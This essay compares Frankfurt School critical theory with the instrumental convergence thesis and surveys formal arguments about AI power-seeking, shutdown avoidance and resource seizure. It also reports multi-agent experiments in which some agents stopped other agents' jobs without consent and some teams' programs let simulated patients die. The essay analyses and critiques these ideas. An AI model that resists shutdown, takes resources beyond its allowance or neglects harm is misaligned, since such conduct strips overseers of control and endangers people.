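Omohundro's drives included self-improvement, rational behaviour, self-protection, the protection of one's utility function, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. Bostrom gave a reason for each of the five instrumental goals on his list:

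- Self-preservation: if an agent's goal concerns the future, it can usually do more for that goal by still being there. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.
- Goal preservation: an agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them.
- Better reasoning: this helps an agent choose better means, whatever they are means to.
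- Better technology: this lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials.
- Resources: an agent can turn matter and energy into computers, factories or spacecraft, which serve very different goals.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applied the idea of resource acquisition to a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. The machine would have a reason to acquire unlimited matter for its computers, and he observed that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources".

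The list has exceptions. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to invent better technology would delay the milk. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes whether rational agents need to preserve their goals at all. But Bostrom claimed only that his five goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so a few exceptions do not refute him.

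### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom says that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims and adds a third, that agents will pursue such things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that AI could be catastrophic needs the third claim.

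Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he would rather spend his time on other things and would probably fail. Thorstad could use more money too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people who want money or influence want to rule the world.

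Even the claim about usefulness is a little vague, because whether an action is useful depends on the alternative. Taking the stairs improves a man's chances of getting fit compared with taking the lift, but not compared with going for a run. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support a dangerous version of the thesis. The mathematical arguments largely avoid this problem by specifying exactly which options the agent has.

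### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose people are about to switch off an agent. If it lets them, the result is outcome A. If it stays on, it can bring about either B or C, and resisting does not itself reduce its utility. We know nothing about its goals, so we set the utility of each outcome by spinning a wheel marked from 0 to 1, once per outcome. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest number. Accepting shutdown is best only if A gets the highest number, so staying on is best with probability 2/3.

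If the agent can choose among n outcomes by staying on, the shutdown outcome has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best, so staying on is best with probability n/(n + 1). That is 90 per cent for nine outcomes and 99.9 per cent for 999. The agent stays on because the outcome it likes best is probably one that it can't get by shutting down, and it doesn't need to fear death or enjoy being on.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result of this kind. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. Such a model has states, each with a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. Shutdown is modeled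 as a state that the agent can never leave.

They took a reward function and considered every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, so they didn't need to assume that rewards are drawn at random. For example, if the rewards are 3, 1 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to A, B and C. Two of these give the 3 to A and favour shutdown, and the other four favour staying on.

The proof exchanges the rewards of A and B in each assignment that favours shutdown. Each exchange produces an assignment that favours staying on, and no two produce the same one. So at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutdown, whatever the three rewards are.

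In larger environments, Turner and colleagues proved this for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Most reward functions have nothing to do with the game's score, but most still favour avoiding the ghost, because a living player can go on to thousands of other situations. For less patient agents, they could prove similar results only in environments with symmetries that are hard to find.

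In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) obtained a stronger result by using more than one swap. In the shutdown example, exchanging A with C produces a second set of assignments that favour staying on, so twice as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutdown. In a small environment from the earlier paper, they showed that at least three-quarters of the shuffled reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

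### What if some goals are likelier than others?

All these results treat shutdown like any other outcome, but an agent's designers probably would not, since they want to be able to switch it off. Suppose they add 0.5 to whatever utility the wheel gives shutdown (A). With two other outcomes, the probability that staying on is best falls from 67 per cent to 21 per cent. With 999 other outcomes, it is still just under 50 per cent, because half the time the wheel gives A more than 0.5, which brings its total above 1, and no other outcome can beat that. Adding more outcomes can never raise the probability above 50 per cent, whereas without the bonus it can bring the probability as close to 100 per cent as desired.

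A bias the other way would make resistance more likely. If designers train an agent to finish long projects and never reward it for stopping, its utility for A may always be the lowest of the three, in which case staying on would always be best. The symmetric calculation is a reasonable guess only for someone who knows nothing about how the agent got its goals.

Turner and colleagues point out that some shuffled reward functions may be more likely than others, that designers usually try to specify good ones, and that the policies agents learn in practice are rarely optimal. They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power, though they expect their main conclusions to hold more widely.

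Thorstad thinks that counting shuffled goals tells us very little about any actual agent. He would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these outcomes, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Each further crime we add to his options, such as blackmail or murder, increases the number of shuffled goals that favour crime but hardly increases the chance that he will commit one.

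That is right about people with a decent upbringing, but it doesn't settle how closely an AI system's goals match what its designers intended. If training gives the system almost exactly the intended goals, the count of shuffled goals doesn't matter. The more accidental the system's goals are, the more the count matters. The bonus of 0.5 is a case in between, where designers have influenced the agent's goals without controlling them. So using the theorems to predict how an AI system will behave requires knowing how accurate its training is, which has to be established separately.

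Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how we count states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could then make an agent safe by adding enough of these harmless states.

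Nobody would rely on this, because an agent would probably care very little about which sheep it was counting. But then we can't treat every state as a separate thing for the agent to want, and the same applies to the original example. If B and C differ only in the colour of a lamp, and the agent doesn't care about lamps, they always have the same utility, so staying on is best with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. A defender of the theorem can answer that the world outside a switched-off computer contains many more things an agent might care about than the colour of a lamp. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such a claim.

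### Plans and kinds of plan

Gallow also draws goals at random but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that how much she likes each possible course of events has the same expected value, is as likely to be above that value as below it by the same amount, and is independent of how much she likes the others. He asks whether she is more likely to choose a given act than she would be if she picked one of her options at random.

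He proves that for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The same is true of whole plans, if she can choose one at the start and commit herself to it. In that case, she is just as likely to prefer a plan to spend a century gardening as a plan to spend it gathering resources.

This is consistent with the shutdown example. The agent there is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, and likewise for A and C. Staying on is best two times out of three because two of the three plans involve staying on. Gallow accepts this, and finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. If she is offered a different prize each day for many days, and taking one ends the game, she will very probably turn down the first, because her favourite is probably one of the later prizes.

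But having more choices later is different from being safe. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option straight away, while many begin with a round of roulette. Gallow concludes that if Sia binds herself to a plan, she is much more likely to play than not.

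This is absurd as a prediction about any agent that someone might build. It follows from assuming that Sia may care as much about how many rounds she plays as about anything that happens afterwards. Gallow has a good reason for allowing such desires, since a machine that values calculating pi for its own sake may not want to stop calculating in order to eliminate humanity, and we can't rule that out in advance. But if we assume that an agent is equally likely to want every detail of its conduct for its own sake, most of what it does will not be a means to anything, and we should not expect to find many instrumental goals.

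A reader made a related objection to Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of the paper. The reader imagined an agent that makes a million small changes to the world, one after another, but can use its first turn to improve its technology and so make every later change ten times larger. If we compare one plan that begins with the improvement to one that doesn't, the first may be no more likely to be better than worse. Yet nearly all the best plans could begin with the improvement, and this is what people mean by convergence. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, defines the idea in the same way, by whether the best plans for at least 90 per cent of utility functions fall into a certain class.

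Gallow had replied to the reader's first version of the objection by pointing to two opposing biases. There may be more plans that begin by seeking power, which favours them, but their results are harder to predict, which counts against them. He did not know which bias was stronger. The reader answered that we can remove both by making everything predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it begins by seeking power.

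If Sia's desires about each complete course of events are independent, every plan in the reader's example is equally likely to be best, and improving technology is no more likely than any other first move to belong to the best plan. The reader gets convergence by assuming that Sia cares about the state of the world and not about how she changed it, and that large changes usually matter more to her than tiny ones. Most goals that people would give a machine fit these assumptions. Gallow's result is therefore a good objection to the claim that convergence follows from total ignorance of an agent's goals, but a weaker one to the claim that it follows when the goals are about results.

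Gallow derives the bias towards predictable results himself, on the further assumption that Sia's desires follow a bell curve. An act with one certain outcome is as good or as bad as that outcome, but a gamble's expected utility averages over many outcomes, so it usually falls in the middle and is seldom the highest. Gallow thinks this makes Sia, if anything, less likely to improve her own mind, since she can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would do.

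He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose that new desires would make Sia choose a, while her present ones leave her free to choose a or b. Even if she cares about the change for its own sake, she is comparing one outcome with the better of two others, as in the shutdown example. If her utilities for all three outcomes come from a single distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

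Gallow warns that an outcome can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither. He therefore thinks the biases he describes give only weak support to the idea that a superintelligent machine would be catastrophic by default.

### Resources for an agent that doesn't care

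In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) ask what an agent would do in a place it doesn't care about, rather than drawing goals at random. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region and divides its resources among the regions, and some actions produce new resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region.

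Suppose the agent cares only about the number of paperclips in one region, and people live in another. It can build solar panels in the people's region, which take energy to build but later produce more than they took. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a strategy a cheap lunch. As long as the agent can spare the initial energy, adding a cheap lunch never makes its plan worse, because it doesn't care what happens to the people's region. If its best plan for making paperclips needs the surplus energy, the agent will build the panels.

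They use the model to answer writers who expected intelligent machines to become ethical because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals. The agent in the model trades only as long as it gains more from trade than it could by force. They conclude that the agent will leave people alone only if its utility function assigns some value to the region where those people live, and perhaps not even then, since it might gain more elsewhere by interfering.

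Of all the formal arguments, this one comes closest to the catastrophic claim, because the agent takes resources from people and not only from an empty part of the universe. But the conclusion depends heavily on the argument's assumptions. It assumes that more resources never hinder the agent, and that the agent faces no uncertainty, so it never risks a failed attempt to seize anything. It also assumes that the agent's utility depends only on the final outcome, which excludes any agent that objects to stealing as such.

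The most important assumption is that the system is indifferent to people. A system that cared a great deal about people would not take their land for solar panels, and one that cared slightly might, depending on how much it needed the energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are right that we can't rely on an indifferent machine to leave people alone just because there are plenty of resources elsewhere. Their model does not address whether anyone will build such a machine.

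### Can we rank every option by power?

An agent that survives or gains resources can usually do more than before. Tarsney tries to state this generally, without Markov decision processes or separate regions. In his framework, an expected-utility maximiser faces a series of choices and chance events, and its position at any point determines which gambles over final outcomes it could bring about. It has more power when this set of gambles is larger.

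He assumes that a random agent is as likely to have one assignment of utilities to outcomes as any reordering of the same utilities, that no utility function is impossible, and that the agent has no chance of being indifferent between all outcomes. He calls a ranking of positions weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it will do so with probability 1. To qualify, a ranking must meet the definition under every distribution of utility functions that satisfies the three assumptions.

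"Larger" can mean several things, and Tarsney obtains a different result for each of four definitions:

| One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| every gamble the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| every gamble the other offers, with room to adjust the probabilities a little in any direction | Absolute |
| every gamble the other offers after some relabelling of the outcomes, and at least one more | Weak only |
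| every gamble the other offers after some relabelling, with room to adjust in any direction | Strict |

The first definition covers information an agent can get without giving anything up, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. It also covers survival, if an agent that stays on can get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing. In the earlier example it couldn't, so one agent in three preferred to shut down. If doing nothing also led to A, none of them would need to shut down. The second definition fits money or energy that would help with any goal, though Tarsney admits that real resources are not quite like this.

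The third definition is closer to what people ordinarily mean by power, since it doesn't matter which outcomes an agent can control. But an action can give more power in this sense without a random agent being more likely to take it. Suppose one action gives a 1/2 chance of A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. A second action lets the agent choose between two gambles. The chances of A, B and C are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in one gamble, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the other. The second action gives more power, because exchanging the labels A and B turns the first action's gamble into one of these two. But an agent will take the first action if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A, so a random agent is equally likely to take either.

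Gallow objects that results like the first two are uninteresting. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful, but so are birthday candles you can have without giving anything up, and nobody expects machines to hoard those. Tarsney answers that his results also apply to choices in which gaining power requires some sacrifice. An agent that is certain to prefer a more powerful position will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

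A more serious limitation is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the first two definitions can seldom rank them. The other two can rank more, because they allow relabelling, but there are still many pairs of positions that none of the four can rank. Tarsney proves that no better definition would solve this. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. With the veto, it can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a 1/3 chance each. With the boost, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three then have a 1/6 chance each.

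An agent that is easy to please might give three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0, which makes the veto worth 1 to it and the boost 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, which makes the veto worth 1/3 and the boost 1/2. Even if each agent is equally likely to favour or dislike any of the four outcomes, we can't predict its choice without knowing how demanding it is. Any measure that ranks one of these positions as more powerful will mispredict one kind of agent, and Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking by power can be convergent, even weakly.

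Turner and colleagues had found a related gap in their own framework. They measure an agent's power roughly by the average reward it could earn across many reward functions if it acted optimally. In one environment, an agent that goes north can reach any of three states, and one that goes north-east can reach only two of them. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going north gives the agent a power of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3. But two times out of three the best state is one of the two to the north-east, and going north first would be a detour, so most agents there do better to take the option with less power.

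### How far would an agent go?

Near-absolute power is a partial exception to this limit. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, including the one it likes best, however hard it is to please. No expected-utility maximiser would therefore prefer another position. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, so the convergence thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining it.

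Even if near-absolute power would benefit an agent, whether it should try to get it depends on its chance of success and on how good its life is without it. Suppose that an attempt is worth almost 1 to the agent if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If living quietly among people is worth 0.9, the agent should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above about 90 per cent. If living quietly is worth 0.2, a chance of a little over 20 per cent is enough. Two rational agents may therefore choose differently even if they like the same outcomes best. Tarsney therefore expects much less from the thesis if future AI agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful cannot come near absolute power and the attempt is usually risky.

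Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. Suppose some friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. When agents want different things and don't defer to each other, power probably depends at least partly on who can stop whom, but Tarsney leaves it to others to prove when it does.

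Thorstad thinks the theorem about shutdown falls short here. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but their proof concerns only an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown. The proof helps to answer the objection that we could always switch off a machine that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that a machine would try. An agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to put itself in a better position to do so, but it may threaten nobody.

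Avoiding shutdown could itself provide the step that Thorstad finds missing, if an agent could reliably stay on only by taking control from the people who can switch it off. That might be true of some agents in some situations. Others could hide, persuade people, or make themselves too useful to switch off, and a proof would have to show that these methods would not be enough to keep them on.

A common informal argument tries to fill the gap by saying that AI systems will probably be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it would not overthrow humanity to increase tea drinking. Catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or one that cares so much about something else that it outweighs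 that concern.

He doubts that training errors will be so large in systems that understand human instructions well. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood the instruction better than a crude maximiser would, but it is weaker evidence of what a much more capable system would do if it had the opportunity, because an agent could understand such reasons without caring about them.

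Thorstad requires an argument that catastrophic pursuit of power is likely, and he is right that nobody has proved this. Tarsney sets a lower bar for concern. He says a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be most useful to calculate the chance that such an agent seeks power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. To do this, we would need to know how training shapes an agent's goals and what the agent could lose by seeking power.

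## Do the two arguments describe the same danger?

How far an artificial agent would go in seeking power depends partly on how its training shapes its goals. Horkheimer and Adorno would also have asked what the people training it are after, and whether those people could stop if they wanted to. A reader who accepts both arguments may therefore worry about the machine, the society that builds it, or both.

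### Premise by premise

| | Horkheimer and Adorno | Omohundro and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Who reasons? | People in a class society, and its firms and states | A single artificial agent |
| Where do the ends come from? | Taste, custom and the interests of the strong, because people no longer think reason can judge ends | The agent's design and training, which could produce almost any end |
| Why does survival matter? | Anyone who neglects it goes under, and people agree on no other end | Most goals go better if the agent is still there to pursue them |
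| Why does power matter? | To survive, people have to control nature, each other and their own impulses | Matter, energy and influence help with most goals |
| Is the result necessary? | No, it came about in a particular history | It holds in any period, for most goals, unless something counteracts it |
| What would prevent it? | A society that can reason about what its work is for | Giving the agent the right goals, or stopping it from acting on the wrong ones |

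The two arguments are most alike on survival. A composer has to pay her rent whatever music she wants to write, just as Omohundro's chess robot has to stay switched on whatever opening it plays. Neither needs to care about survival for its own sake, and to that extent Horkheimer and Adorno's social argument is instrumental convergence applied to people who must earn a living. But Horkheimer and Adorno also said that survival becomes the end rather than the means. Bostrom's thesis has no equivalent, since his paperclip-making machine would let people melt it down if this produced more paperclips.

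The two arguments are alike on power mostly in their wording. Domination, as Horkheimer and Adorno use the term, requires a master and somebody who obeys, while power in Tarsney's sense is a range of options. Someone can have a lot of one and little of the other: Robinson Crusoe, before he meets Friday, can do almost anything he likes with his island but rules nobody, and a prison guard who has to follow the rule book has few options but rules forty men. Horkheimer and Adorno also thought that people must suppress their own impulses to gain power, and this sacrifice is central to their argument. An expected-utility maximiser has no impulses apart from the preferences in its utility function, so it has nothing to suppress.

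The two arguments also differ in whether the powerful need their victims. Horkheimer and Adorno describe people who are needed, and who have some protection because they can strike or work badly. Odysseus cannot get past the Sirens without his rowers, so he has to keep them alive and fairly willing. Bostrom's machine that calculates the digits of pi has no use for people except as material, so they lack that protection.

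The behaviour also arises differently in the two arguments. Bostrom's agent works out that resources would help it. The merchants in Weber's textile trade did not have to work anything out, because those who kept their short hours and high prices went out of business. Competition can fill a market with firms that seek profit even if few of the people in them set out to do so. But this process needs many competitors and some time, whereas a single machine that plans well enough can start seeking resources without either.

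### Ends that come from outside

A recent paper, *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, connects an AI agent's instrumental goals with its makers. According to Aristotle, an oak grows towards a form that belongs to its own nature, while a bed has a purpose only because carpenters and sleepers give it one. The paper puts AI systems in the same class as beds. Their instrumental goals then follow by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning whatever is required to reach some end, as a house requires bricks and beams. If developers train a system to plan far ahead and then run it where computing time is scarce, it may have to acquire computing time, although nobody asked it to.

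Other troublesome behaviour is accidental on this account. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a training method, a user's request and a fault in a network can combine to produce behaviour that nobody aimed at.

"Necessity" is a strong word for most of these cases. A builder without bricks can use timber, and an agent short of computing time can do a smaller job or ask for more. Bostrom claimed only that resources are useful. The paper concludes that people should manage instrumental goals because they cannot eliminate them as they would a software bug. Yet it also suggests limiting how far ahead systems plan, which would remove some of the reasons to gather resources. So the conclusion holds only while the goal and the environment stay the same.

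The account is more useful for explaining where ends come from. On this account, people may impose different ends on one system through its training, its deployment and the institution that runs it. A company may want a tax program to keep customers subscribing, while the customers want to file their returns and forget about them. If the program starts making tax look harder than it is, an engineer who examined only the program would miss the part of the explanation that lies in the company, where the critical theorists would have looked first.

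### The society as the reasoner

The Frankfurt School saw a machine as only part of a technology. Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, explain that Herbert Marcuse, a colleague of Horkheimer's at the Institute, accepted that people can use the same machine for different purposes, but held that they always use it within some social order. He objected to technocracy, in which technical efficiency replaces political choice, but he also opposed any revolt against industry. Delanty and Harris give the example of the washing machine, which freed many women from tedious work and was also one of the products that industrial capitalists most wanted to sell them.

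Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, applied this kind of criticism to computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), whose last chapter is "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason". He drew on Horkheimer and distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment about what matters. He feared that people would come to treat every conflict as a technical problem because they had a machine for solving technical problems.

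Weizenbaum thought this had already happened. After the Second World War, American welfare offices and banks had more paperwork than their clerks could handle. Buying computers allowed them to keep their existing institutions instead of reorganising, for instance by having neighbourhoods run their own welfare services. He also described how the Pentagon used computers to turn true reports of the secret bombing of Cambodia into false ones. Senior officials believed the false reports, and nobody in particular seemed to be responsible for them.

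The Pentagon's computers had no goals of their own and did what their operators wanted, so the danger Weizenbaum describes is different from the one Bostrom describes. It requires only an obedient machine and an institution that nobody holds to account. Even a perfect method of giving machines the goals their owners intend would not reduce it.

Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, connected the two dangers in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He began with Elon Musk's example of a machine built to pick strawberries that covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that corporations are already such machines. He thought the strawberry picker lacked what he called insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's actions make sense. The people who run a company have this ability, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He suspected that technology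 executives imagine a ruthless machine because they have run their own companies ruthlessly.

Chiang's comparison between companies and machines is partly sound. A bakery, a newspaper and an arms manufacturer have different purposes, but all need money, staff and permission to operate, so the convergence thesis fits them fairly well. A company, however, acts only through people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. Courts can dissolve it, and most companies disappear without anyone having to fight them. Chiang used the comparison to question the fear of machines, but it could equally support that fear. If people have had trouble restraining organisations that depend on them at every step, they may have more trouble restraining software that depends on them less.

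*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from institutions' dependence on people. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI systems come to do the work more cheaply, that need shrinks. A government that relies on taxes from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments that rely on oil revenue. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI. All this can happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone wanting the result.

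This argument concerns a whole society, as the critical theorists' does, but it shares the AI researchers' concern with people whom nobody needs any more, and it describes how the rowers might become superfluous. It relies on competition, whereas Bostrom relies on calculation, so doubts about the power-seeking theorems do not affect it. Its weak point is timing, because people would have to let their influence decline while they still had enough of it to tax the machines or share in their ownership. Norway's government remained responsive to voters after the country found oil, but its democracy was already strong by then.

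### Doubts about the people who give the warning

Some critics go further and treat the fear of superintelligence as a product of instrumental reason. In *Whose Survival?*, Højme (2019) uses *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to criticize Bostrom's ethics. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could destroy intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what such life might become. He thinks altruists should prioritize reducing these risks because the expected benefit is far larger than that of other good causes.

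Højme replies that arithmetic has here acquired the authority that myths once had. The category "Earth-originating intelligent life" is also so broad that it obscures individual people, which is Adorno's complaint about identity thinking. Højme asks us to imagine that an asteroid will strike in six months and that people can escape only by spacecraft. Humanity would count as saved even though the seats would probably go to the rich and the well connected.

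The objection to counting survivors without asking who they are is fair, but it gives no reason to doubt that the asteroid is coming, or to refuse to deflect it, which would save the poor along with everyone else. Likewise, someone could reject everything Bostrom says about future lives and still fear a machine that threatened people alive now.

In Højme's summary, one kind of existential catastrophe that Bostrom lists is the "whimper", in which a civilisation survives and advances but slowly loses almost everything that people value today. Since Bostrom counts this as a catastrophe, he evidently does not regard survival as enough. The whimper is very close to Horkheimer and Adorno's idea of a self-preservation that destroys what it was supposed to preserve.

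A critic who follows Habermas would examine the warning about superintelligence as a contribution to public debate. Habermas thought that speakers who want agreement, and are not just trying to get their way, have to say what is true, mean what they say, and appeal to norms that their listeners could accept. The critic can argue that the warning fails all three conditions. On this view, it is false because intelligence belongs to living people who share a world, so no machine could have it. It is insincere because the executives who issue it gain from making their products sound powerful. And it appeals to a norm that listeners could not accept, because it puts hypothetical people in the far future ahead of those whom existing systems already treat unfairly.

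Of these charges, only the one about intelligence bears on whether the danger is real, and it does not apply to Bostrom's thesis. His thesis requires a machine that predicts and plans well, and such a machine would not have to be conscious or share anybody's way of life.

The charge about motives has had more influence. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it, and calls their warnings politics disguised as prediction. To illustrate where power lies, he recalls how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned.

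But a suspect origin doesn't make an argument false. If a man who sells burglar alarms tells us about break-ins on our street, his motive is a reason not to take his word for it, but we can still ask the neighbours. Omohundro published the convergence argument years before OpenAI existed, and sceptics such as Gallow and Thorstad have been able to check its steps without trusting him. Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim, as when a company describes how an unreleased model behaved in its own tests. A company's motives can also conflict, since it may gain both from seeming to build something powerful and from regulators believing it is safe.

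This reply doesn't answer O'Sullivan's complaint about attention. A real danger can still be convenient for those who talk about it, if it leads governments to write rules for future systems and neglect the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm directs today. Governments therefore have reason to write those rules and also protect such workers. O'Sullivan grants that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control that later proved useful for policy.

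### Is reason to blame, or capitalism?

Another objection comes from within critical theory. Walsh (2024), in *Alienation and Autonomy*, argues that Horkheimer, Adorno and Habermas all misunderstood capitalism because they adopted the critique of instrumental reason. Walsh also blames this critique for the Frankfurt School's Eurocentrism and its tendency to drift into moral theory detached from any account of society. Walsh concludes that critical theory should abandon the critique and return to studying capitalism, including how it works as a form of power.

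Weber's example of the textile trade supports this. The merchants gave up their short hours because they faced a new penalty for going home early, not because they had started to reason in a new way.

Yet the same pressure exists without a market. The Soviet Union abolished private ownership of industry and still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons, because each government feared what the other would do if it fell behind. Walsh may be right that Horkheimer and Adorno blamed reason for something that institutions do, but only some of those institutions are capitalist. A state laboratory with a foreign rival could be as hard to stop as a company.

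### Organisations made of agents

Researchers can now test part of the social claim directly by building small organisations of AI agents and seeing whether an organisation does things its members would not do alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that ran on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In this exercise, every patient with sepsis whom the program missed died. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and sending one home cost $500.

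No program could meet both targets. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and even a program that treated 27 of them and no one else would have cost $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two slightly weaker models and five or less for the two weakest. But on a second task, where agents had to balance the number of views of recommended news articles against the articles' accuracy, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

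To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely than single agents to do these things. Controlling for all three behaviours reduced the single agents' average advantage in the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The reviewing model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

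Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

Dividing up a job can therefore lead a group to neglect an end that any one of its members would have served alone. The coders were in much the same position as Weber's accountant, whose job requires her to keep her opinion of brandy to herself. But the team members and the single agent were the same model, so the difference came from the organisation, not from a defect in how its members reason. The remedy was also far smaller than anything Horkheimer and Adorno had in mind. No team sought power or tried to preserve itself, and the teams' programs missed patients largely because nobody had the job of checking.

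Those agents all worked towards a shared goal. Agents that serve different people are closer to a market. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) covers 77 scenarios with such agents. In one group of scenarios, between four and sixteen researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result when they could message each other. A single agent that served all the researchers achieved 64 per cent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

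Horkheimer might have expected the agents to fight over the budget, and some did. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times a run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. The larger Sonnet 5 teams failed instead because, in groups of sixteen, only one agent in ten ever did anything.

Runs with these takeovers usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without them. Taking control was therefore useful, but the Opus 5 agents still refrained, which supports Thorstad's point that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. The agents' behavior depended on both competition for a scarce resource and the model they ran on, and so presumably on how its developers had trained it.

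Instructions also mattered in another group of scenarios, where patients' agents competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic. When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A single agent serving all the patients had reached 84.3 per cent without these instructions. Someone outside these small societies who could instruct every agent could therefore easily undo much of the harm. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that develop on their own may have no such person.

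### A six-week delay

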